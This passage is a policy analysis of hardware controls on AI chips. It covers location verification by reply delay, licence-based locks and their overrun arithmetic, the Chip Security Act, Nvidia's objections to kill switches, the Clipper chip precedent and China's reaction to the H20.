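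The issuer might be wrong about *C*, the harm done by one wrongful stop. If it acts on every alarm because it believes *C* is 1, and *C* is actually 100, the policy will avert 60,000 units of harm but cause about 1.1 million through wrongful stops. The policy does more harm than good if *C* is above about 5.4. The owners bear the harm from wrongful stops, so the issuer has little reason to estimate *C* carefully.

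Three assumptions keep *C* low in the model, and each could fail. The first is that errors are independent. A customer whose chips stop by mistake may be able to rent others, but not if a badly written rule stops every chip in the country. Each owner then loses more than if only its own chips had stopped. Automatic systems are especially prone to such widespread errors because many chips run the same software.

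The model also depends on someone finding each error quickly. If the issuer's staff can review 100 stopped cases a day, they could clear the 100 strong alarms in one day but would need 111 days to clear all 11,100 cases arriving together. An innocent owner near the end of the queue would lose more than three months of computing, so the large number of stops would make each mistake more harmful. A low threshold makes sense only if the issuer can review cases about as fast as it creates them.

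A new licence cannot undo any harm an error caused to people who were relying on the chip's work, which weakens the remaining assumption that errors are easy to repair.

The value of *H* can matter as much as *C*. If a stopped developer could finish half of the forbidden work on other chips, the stop might avert only half the harm, and the threshold would nearly double. For people who fear extinction, *H* is so large that the threshold is tiny even when *C* is large. With *H* at 1 million and *C* at 100, it is about 0.01%. At that level almost any suspicion would justify a stop, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% one. Reversibility therefore makes the most difference to people who expect serious but limited harm, because for them the size of *C* can change the decision.

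### What economists say about irreversible choices

The model treats each stop as a single decision, but a reversible stop also gives the issuer time to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar choice about land. A government that preserves a wilderness now can still develop it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after developing it. If the government expects to learn more about the wilderness's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, even if the government isn't averse to risk. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

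For example, suppose that damming a valley is worth 20 this year or 15 next year. The undammed valley is equally likely to be worth 36 or nothing, and the government will find out which next year. If it had to make a final decision now, it would build the dam, because 20 is more than the valley's average value of 18. But if it waits, it can keep the valley if that is worth 36 and build the dam for 15 if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 25.5 on average, which is more than the 20 from building now, so the government should wait.

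Supporters of reversible enforcement can argue for stopping a suspicious training run because the run can continue if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a dangerous model once it gets out. The same reasoning supports building an off switch before there is agreement to use it, since governments may know much more about the risks by the time the chips are in place.

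The extra value comes entirely from what people learn while they wait. A three-day stop can be worth a lot if investigators use it to examine the training run, but if nobody investigates, it only causes delay. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would have to last far longer. They say that the field doesn't yet have even a theoretical plan for solving the main safety problems, and that the research could take decades. The halt would be reversible in that governments could lift it, but people would have gone without the benefits of more advanced AI in the meantime.

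Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also supports caution about installing the locks, because installation is harder to undo than any single shutdown. In Petrie's embedded design, the issuer's public key is a permanent part of the circuit. Governments that later regretted their choice of issuer could transfer its power over those chips to another issuer only by obtaining the original issuer's private key. Otherwise, they would have to wait for owners to replace the hardware.

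## The case for chips that report and people who decide

A report-only chip supplies evidence, such as its rough location or a signed receipt for its computations, and people decide how to respond. They might ask the owner for an explanation, send an inspector, block future sales or prosecute. This gives nobody the lasting power that comes with a lock. If the evidence is misleading, an innocent owner has usually lost some time answering questions, but the chips have kept running.

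People can also find out things a chip can't detect. Suppose 500 chips in Malaysia stop answering location checks. The owner may have sold them to a smuggler or be moving them to another building in the same city. An official can phone the owner, ask for shipping records and visit the new site. Chips that locked themselves whenever a check failed would stop working in both cases.

Aarne and Petrie point out that reporting gives governments no new way to restrict anyone directly. Owners would know what their chips were disclosing and could refuse illegal demands. Reporting might make some kinds of surveillance slightly easier, but they think a government intent on surveillance already has plenty of other tools.

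Reporting could also start much sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* collects methods that governments could put in place within about a year, whereas hardened locks would take several years.

The main drawback of reporting is that a chip in the wrong hands keeps working while people investigate. If it has reached a country that won't cooperate, they may never recover it. So the case for reporting depends on how good the evidence is and whether the people who receive it can do anything that matters to the violator.

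### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Most location proposals time a chip's reply to a trusted server. To prove its identity, the chip signs a random number that the server has sent, using a private key that only it holds. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

The delay is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer against a determined cheat, who might send part of the signal by microwave link at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. The true distance is usually well below either limit, because cables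 don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

The limit's usefulness depends on geography. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules it out. But Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, and equipment delays alone could easily take that long.

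The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the American bill of that name, puts the accuracy of these location checks at about 50 miles, or 80 km. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds. Such accuracy therefore requires a trusted server close to the data centre, and probably careful measurement of the local network. For export controls, it is often enough to know which country a chip is in.

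Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are weak indoors and easier to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favors measuring delays for these reasons. It finds that existing chips could do this with software alone, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Investigating the alarms would presumably cost much more.

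The check also depends on the right chip answering. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the chip's private key. A smuggler could then use the chip elsewhere while an ordinary computer in the approved data centre answered with the stolen key. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips.

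### What location checks detect

The most thorough comparison of the options is *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The report considers physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to establish its own location. The three researchers think a good method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

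Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria. The researchers then compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. That is a strong result about value for money, but a cheap method can do well on this measure and still miss many chips. CSET also says that delay measurement has serious limitations and recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

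The two methods complement each other. Delay measurements can cover many chips continually and pick out the few that need attention. An inspector can then look at the racks, check serial numbers and ask who has been using the machines.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and to force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise says the added cost would deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much. He says the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, cannot prevent all smuggling, so it tries to find and break up large smuggling rings before they move more chips. By that standard, a report can be useful even if the chips that prompted it are never recovered.

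A chip's location reveals little about who is using it, however. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad over the internet, and those chips would all pass a location check. The article's other main claim, that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale, looks weaker now that Nvidia has software covering a large number of them.

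Investigators also have to follow up on leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that BIS has extremely constrained resources and that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Better evidence would help the bureau choose its cases, but it could also produce more cases than its staff can handle. A lock would at least have some effect in the cases that nobody investigated.

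### Why rival states might prefer reports to locks

The theoretical argument for reporting is strongest between states, which usually respond to violations by retaliating. Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification agreements over a shared ruleset depends on how quickly states can retaliate. If one state breaks the rules or stops proving that it follows them, the others would probably abandon the rules.

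An appendix to their report sets out the reasoning as a game between two rival blocs that have already made an agreement. Each can keep to it or defect. If one defects, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and they race to develop the most powerful AI.

The model uses these quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.
- Winning the race is worth *W*. Losing it is worth 0.
- The race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs with probability *c*. A catastrophe is also worth 0.
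- If there is no catastrophe, the first bloc to defect wins with probability *p*.

The first defector can therefore expect *W*(1 − *c*)*p*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

In their example, *W* is at most 1.5 and *c* is at least 10%. They chose a fairly low *W* because they assume states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. Their estimate of *c* starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They set *c* higher because they assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future the respondents had in mind, and that some catastrophes would fall short of extinction.

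The main text of their report says that the agreement could hold if the first defector's chance of winning is no more than 75%. The arithmetic doesn't quite work:

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125

This is slightly more than 1, so defecting would be slightly worthwhile. The exact limit is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%, as the appendix gives. The difference is only rounding, but the example sits on the boundary. The main text also gives the value of winning as at least 1.5, but the argument only works if it is at most 1.5.

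A formula in the appendix contains a larger error. It gives 1/*W* as the risk of catastrophe above which nobody would defect, however likely they were to win. Setting *p* to 1 in the stability condition gives 1 − 1/*W* instead. When *W* is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, which strengthens the case for agreements.

The next table shows the value of defecting under different assumptions. A bloc that cares only about its expected payoff would defect wherever that value is above 1.

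| First defector's chance of winning | *W* = 1.5, *c* = 10% | *W* = 2, *c* = 10% | *W* = 2, *c* = 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.20 |

Aarne and Petrie expect that with quick detection, the first defector's chance of winning would stay close to 50%, because the other bloc can immediately start using its own unrestricted chips. The agreement is then stable in every column. Under a ruleset, the other bloc's chips would still be locked. If that raised the defector's chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be the better choice in every column.

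A state that had secretly escaped the rules could also refuse to sign any changes to them. If its signature were required, the other states could not lawfully loosen the limits on their own chips, and only the state that had escaped would be unconstrained. Aarne and Petrie worry that this might concentrate power in one state or provoke the others into drastic action. They think this possibility alone could lead important states to reject a ruleset agreement.

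Even so, the model leaves out much of the appeal of locks, because it considers whether a state would gain from defecting but not whether it could defect. A good ruleset might last for decades because nobody finds a way around it, even if any state that found one would use it. Aarne and Petrie accept that tampering with chips one at a time would be slow, but they worry about a software flaw that could unlock a very large number at once. If such a flaw is sufficiently unlikely, the ruleset could be the safer choice.

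They also acknowledge that treating a lost race as no better than a catastrophe is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to a human rival than see everyone killed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the defector's chance of winning would have to stay below about 68%, not 74%. A verification agreement with fast detection could still work under that lower limit, but with less margin.

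Verification agreements may be less likely to break down, but a breakdown could be worse because neither bloc's chips would be locked. In the model, this extra danger makes defecting less attractive, but a government could misjudge the danger and defect anyway.

Aarne and Petrie prefer verification except where a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe. In that case, retaliation would come too late and a ruleset would be more stable. But nearly real-time verification might leave the violator only hours, and in April 2025 they did not find it especially plausible that this would be enough time for either outcome.

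A state that is already ahead may not want to join either kind of agreement. If it had an 80% chance of winning the race and valued winning at 1.5, it would prefer an equal agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make joining worthwhile.

This reasoning does not apply to smugglers, who are not members of an agreement and lose nothing when others abandon one. Reports can stop smugglers only if investigators and prosecutors act on them or companies refuse to sell to the smugglers again.

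### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been trying to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters check that advanced AI chips are still where they are supposed to be. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site and delay measurements from a trusted server. An American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could instead certify that it still has them all. Data centres with no internet connection could use the audits or the certificates.

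Under the July draft, an exporter with credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands illegally or been tampered with would have to tell BIS promptly. Officials would then decide what to do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that a chip using delay measurements would keep working normally even if someone moved it, and that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless there was a problem to report.

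The draft also says that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts where a chip will work). This is weaker than the explicit ban the Action Fund describes. Manufacturers could still build such mechanisms, and it is less clear whether the Secretary could require them under other parts of the Act. The same draft includes an instruction to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function, apparently among wording that the drafters were striking out. Congress therefore seems to have considered studying something like remote disablement, then moved away from it.

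*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of a later version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. BIS would receive a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited destination, after the company had reasonable time to check or repair it. This differs substantially from waiting for credible information. An owner who blocked the checks would trigger a report, much as an owner who blocks a renewal triggers a shutdown under an expiring licence.

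Rehman complains that the deadlines are too long. The Secretary would have a year to introduce the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. A study of better mechanisms could take two years, and the Secretary could then take another two to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026 on those terms, the better mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner might have time to move or replace incriminating hardware. Keeping a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it would be optional.

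In July 2026, the bill's supporters in the Senate gave it a faster route by adding it to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures restricting chip technology for China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Much of the technology industry opposed all three. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government also objected.

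On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the three measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. As of early December, Congress had not yet voted on the final package, whose wording may differ from the earlier drafts.

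### Nvidia and Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has publicly objected to kill switches in its chips, but location checks are a separate matter. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who wants to license advanced GPUs, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his claim.

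Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and his recollection alone would be weak evidence, but it fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop", and reports that working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. It is still uncertain how well the checks would withstand smugglers' attempts to defeat them.

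Nvidia then took steps towards tracking its chips without waiting for the law. Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that neocloud providers outside the United States would have to use it. The company says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

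Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The new requirement should help Nvidia notice when a known customer's chips disappear, but it will help less with buyers Nvidia doesn't know. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and the final buyer may never install the software.

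## The case against a remote switch in the chip

Nvidia is willing to track some of its chips, but it opposes any mechanism that would let someone else switch them off. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its August 2025 statement, gives security as the main reason and calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Engineers protect important systems with several layers of defence so that one failure doesn't disable the whole system. A kill switch undermines this by putting control over many chips in one place, and its builders can't be sure who will end up using it.

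Nvidia also distinguishes between controls that owners choose and controls that others impose on them. It doesn't object to features like remote wipe, which lets people erase a stolen phone, because the phone's owner decides whether to use them. It compares a chip with a built-in remote switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Products already on sale blur this distinction. The iPhone's block on unauthorised applications, which CNAS (2024) cites as an existing hardware control, applies whether or not the owner wants it. Nvidia is also making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neocloud providers outside the United States, although the software does not let Nvidia stop a chip.

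The word "backdoor" also causes some confusion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defines it as hidden, undocumented access to a system. By that definition, an operating licence that every buyer knows about is not a backdoor, although it is a kill switch. Nvidia's warnings about secret access therefore don't apply to the published designs, but its warning about concentrated control does.

Other critics object mainly to the timing. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for mechanisms it considers complex, costly and unproven. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before it passed a law, according to Transformer. Lennart Heim, a co-author of RAND's licensing proposal, is more moderate than Nvidia but warns against adopting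 hardware controls prematurely. CSIS wants NIST, the US government's standards institute, to test feasibility first, and notes that major changes to a chip usually take two to three years. Successful trials would address these objections but not Nvidia's, because even a switch that worked perfectly would concentrate control.

### A weakness shared by every chip

Luke O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that attackers who exploited a mechanism like RAND's licensing scheme could make all American-made semiconductors useless, along with the systems that depend on them. He adds that old chips would keep their flaws for years after the rules had changed.

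To stop chips under a licensing scheme, an attacker would have to interrupt the supply of licences or find a flaw in the lock itself, because there is no stop message to forge. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could keep forbidden chips running, but could not use it to cancel a licence that a chip had already accepted.

The damage from an interruption depends on how much running time owners have left when it starts. Suppose that each licence adds seven days and owners receive a new one when they have three days left. At any moment, their remaining running times are then spread evenly between three and ten days. If an attack takes the issuer offline for less than three days, no chips stop. After five days about 29% have stopped, and after ten days all of them have. With two-day licences that arrive when one day is left, half the chips stop after two days and all of them after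 three.

A flaw in the lock could be worse because it might take effect immediately. Petrie's embedded design mixes several types of security block so that one weakness won't unlock the whole chip, but this gives less protection against sabotage. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks to unlock a chip, but may only need to make one type fail to stop it, because the chip can't work properly without the functions those blocks perform. Adding more types to make a chip harder to unlock could therefore also make it easier to disable.

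Compulsory updates add another risk. AI chips accept firmware signed by their manufacturer, so anyone who stole the signing key could already produce a harmful update. Cautious owners can now wait before installing a new version. If licences only worked with recent firmware, owners couldn't wait long, and a harmful update would reach more chips before anyone noticed the problem.

No licensing scheme of this kind is in use on AI chips, so nobody has attacked one and the claim is a prediction. Other hardware gives it some support. Nvidia mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in ordinary processors that became public in 2018. They exposed data and did not disable anything, but they show that a single mistake can affect a very large share of the world's processors at once.

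The prediction that *all* American chips could fail is much weaker. Nvidia lists MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the equipment that contains its GPUs, but the main proposals cover only data-centre AI chips. CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act also excluded consumer hardware. A scanner with its own GPU would keep working through an attack on the licence system. But a hospital that sends its scans to an AI model in a data centre might lose that service. O'Grady is right that, in that case, lives could depend on whether the hospital had a backup.

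### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and O'Grady both cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The government would hold copies of the keys, an arrangement called key escrow, so that officials with legal authority could listen. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw. Only one commercial phone contained the chip, and political support collapsed.

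The flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze found let users keep the government out. O'Grady wrongly describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the government's backdoor. Each encrypted call began with a block of data that officials needed to find the right key. The receiving chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then go through normally, but officials could not decode it.

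Clipper is therefore better evidence that users can evade a control than that criminals can use it against them. Its central store of keys was a real danger, but so few people bought the chip that this danger was barely tested. Clipper is also only loosely comparable to controls on AI chips, because it gave officials access to private conversations, whereas an operating licence need not reveal anything about the work on a chip.

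The commercial lesson of Clipper is more relevant. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies advertised alternatives to it on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and American firms lost business. However, buyers who dislike a lock on the best AI chips have fewer alternatives than buyers who disliked Clipper, who could easily encrypt their calls another way.

### What happened to the H20

China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip is the best evidence of how foreign customers might react to a remote switch. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with less computing power than its leading products, to comply with American export rules. The American government blocked sales in April 2025 and reversed its decision that summer. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. In its notice, the regulator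 cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such technology.

Chinese authorities then sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025) reports that this was not an outright ban, and that officials acted both because they worried about location tracking and remote shutdown and because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

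National pride may have contributed. On 15 July the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Within a week, and before the summons, the regulator told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Several companies paused or reduced their orders. In September the regulator also told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, although several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

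Nvidia's sales figures suggest that Beijing's permission mattered more than buyers' own fears:

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Chip approved by Washington | Beijing's position | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H20 | Discouraged purchases | About $50 million |
| April 2026 | H200, a more powerful chip | Refused approval | None |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | Allowed limited imports | $2.4 billion |

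The first figure comes from TrendForce, which says Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition for the lack of large orders. The Daily Upside reported no H200 sales the following spring. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began after Beijing loosened its restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Even then, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Later that month, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

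None of these chips has a known remote switch. The H200 is better than the H20, which accounts for some of the increase, but Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers once their government let them. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If so, Beijing might have restricted imports even if nobody in Washington had proposed a lock.

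A rough calculation shows why a company and its government might disagree. Officials in the Biden administration estimated that without the H20, running advanced AI models would cost Chinese companies three to six times as much. At the lower figure, a budget that buys one unit of computing on other chips buys three on H20s. If a foreign government shut the H20s down half the time, the company would still get 1.5 units on average. It would do better with the other chips only if the H20s were off more than two-thirds of the time. But the calculation doesn't account for the timing of shutdowns. An army or a ministry has to expect one during a crisis, when it would need the computing most, and Beijing's warnings were strongest for military and government work.

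The H20 dispute is good evidence that a rival government will object to a foreign switch, or even to the suspicion of one. American proposals raised that suspicion, so discussing a lock can cause diplomatic trouble years before anyone builds it. The dispute provides little evidence that private buyers would refuse locked chips. Because Beijing had other reasons to act, it is also unclear from the dispute how many sales Nvidia lost through fear of a switch.

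It is also weak evidence about friendlier countries. CSIS points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry about American control through its software, but also because of rising costs and a wish for strategic independence. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 106% in a year, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. This shows that the company can grow without China, but not that customers elsewhere would accept a lock. Compulsory Fleet Intelligence may provide the first useful evidence, although customers could well tolerate software that reports on them and still reject hardware that can stop their chips from working.

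### Whether rivals would switch to uncontrolled chips

Critics also predict that mandatory controls would drive other countries to suppliers that don't impose them. O'Grady expects some buyers to choose Chinese chips. CSIS thinks that companies in Europe and Israel could also gain, even with inferior products, by presenting themselves as neutral. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes a similar prediction and argues for giving the US export-control bureau more money and staff instead.

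A remote switch could speed up China's shift to domestic chips, but it can't be the original cause. Officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 by September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act appeared in Congress. Beijing had also used the earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers.

Chinese developers have also been slow to switch away from American chips. In August 2025 Huawei was struggling to make enough advanced chips, and many Chinese companies depended on Nvidia's software. More than a year later, Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese AI model showed signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. Developers who go to that much trouble to use American hardware evidently don't think the alternatives are good enough yet.

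The prediction that a remote switch would drive buyers to other suppliers looks stronger over ten years than over two. A customer who needs chips this year will probably accept unwelcome conditions. A government planning its next several data centres has time to support another supplier, and each sale would help that supplier improve. The United States would then lose both the revenue and its influence over those purchases, and the new chips would be outside any licensing scheme.

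### Designs meant to answer the objections

Supporters of chip locks have tried to make them easier to trust. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* calls for mechanisms that are fully open source, so that every party can examine them. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million to develop such a design in the open. The essay argues that secrecy makes hardware less secure because outside experts can't find its flaws.

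Publishing the chip's design is a good way to address the fear of hidden functions. China's regulator could study the design instead of relying on Nvidia's denials, although it would still need a way to check that the finished chips matched the design. But a buyer who understands every circuit, and finds that the switch works exactly as described, can still object to the government that controls the switch.

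Sharing control among several states addresses that objection more directly. Under the flexHEG plan, the United States could not tighten the rules for Chinese owners by itself, which is meant to make the chips acceptable to rivals. No government has yet agreed to such an arrangement, so rivals' acceptance is still a prediction, as are the critics' warnings.

Limiting the locks to data-centre chips would keep them out of scanners and game consoles, but the boundary isn't always clear. The RTX Pro 6000D, for example, is a workstation chip that buyers can also use for AI. If regulators exempted chips like this, developers could buy them to avoid the locks. Covering them would extend the locks to more ordinary users.

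Finally, locks could increase sales if they led to looser export controls, as IFP and other supporters expect. The H200 is a poor example for this argument because Beijing kept most of the chips out even after Washington approved their sale to ten Chinese companies, and a lock would only have given Beijing another reason to refuse them.

The argument works better for data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the United States issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that these rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. If a data centre in Malaysia could prove which customers its chips were serving, or could block forbidden work automatically, Washington might let it keep more of its business. Its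 owner might well prefer locked chips to none at all.

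## How fast enforcement has to act

Customers and foreign governments object to locks more than to reports, so supporters of locks have to show that automatic action saves enough time to matter. Whether it does depends on which delays it removes and how quickly a violation could do serious damage.

### Where the time goes

The time between the start of a violation and its end has four parts:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + execution

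Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Attribution means working out which chips are involved and who controls them. People then decide what to do. Execution is the time their chosen action takes to stop the computation.

Suppose a developer starts a forbidden training run that will take 29 days. Officials notice it after three days, spend ten more tracing the chips, and take another five to agree on a response. If they then need two weeks to get a court order and enter the building, the developer finishes the model before they arrive. If the chips instead run on one-day licences, the issuer can refuse to renew them, and the run ends by day 19, about two-thirds of the way through. These durations are invented, but they show the limits of a faster off-switch, since 18 of the 19 days pass before the issuer refuses renewal.

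| Response | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report-only chip | Partly automatic | By people | By people | By people, through seizures, fines or blocked sales |
| Licence withheld from a chosen chip | By people, often using reports from chips | By people | By people at the issuer | Automatic, when the current allowance runs out |
| Lapse by default | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only to keep the chip running | Automatic, when the allowance runs out |
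| Rule applied on the chip | Automatic | Not needed | Made in advance | Immediate |

Chip licensing, which Al Ramiah and colleagues count as prevention, is preventive only while the owner has no licence. Once the owner has one, withholding the next is a reaction to something that has already happened.

A rule on the chip removes all four delays, because the guarantee processor checks an operation before the chip performs it. A developer with ten times as many chips would reach the limit sooner but could not go past it. However, the rule only stops violations that people foresaw when they wrote it. If a danger appears that the ruleset doesn't cover, people have to notice it, agree on a new rule and wait for the old ruleset to expire.

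A smuggled chip can lock before its licence is due to expire. Moving a chip requires unplugging it, which in Petrie's embedded design resets the allowance to zero, so the chip arrives locked even if it had months of running time left. The smuggler then has to request a new licence, probably through the original owner, which gives the issuer a chance to check where the chip is.

### Licence length and overrun

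When the chips stay where they are, the length of the licence sets the largest possible overrun. If *n* chips each perform *r* FLOP per second at full speed, and spend a fraction *u* of their capacity on useful work, then in *d* days they perform:

total FLOP = *n* × *r* × *u* × 86,400 × *d*

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds) and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If the owner receives a one-day licence just before the issuer decides to stop the run, the chips can add at most 3.5% of the 10^26 FLOP. With a 90-day licence, they could complete three such runs one after another.

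The next table shows the largest overrun, as a share of 10^26 FLOP, for clusters of different sizes.

| Chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | One-day licence | Seven-day licence | 90-day licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 0.35% | 2.4% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 3.5% | 24% | 311% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 35% | 242% | 3,110% |

Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A monthly licence would be fairly safe for a cluster of 10,000 chips, but with a million chips, even a daily licence would allow about a third of the run. Issuers would therefore have to give larger clusters shorter licences, and shorten licences further as chips become faster.

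Even a small overrun can be too much near the end of a run. If the 100,000-chip run is 97% complete when the issuer refuses to renew, one more day is enough to finish it.

Chips on very short licences soon stop if renewal fails, but owners could guard against this by renewing often and keeping a reserve of running time, instead of holding longer licences. If owners receive each seven-day licence when they have three days left, they can keep running for up to ten days after a decision to stop renewing, or 35% of the 100,000-chip run. One-day licences with the same three-day reserve protect equally well against short outages but cut the maximum to four days, or 14%.

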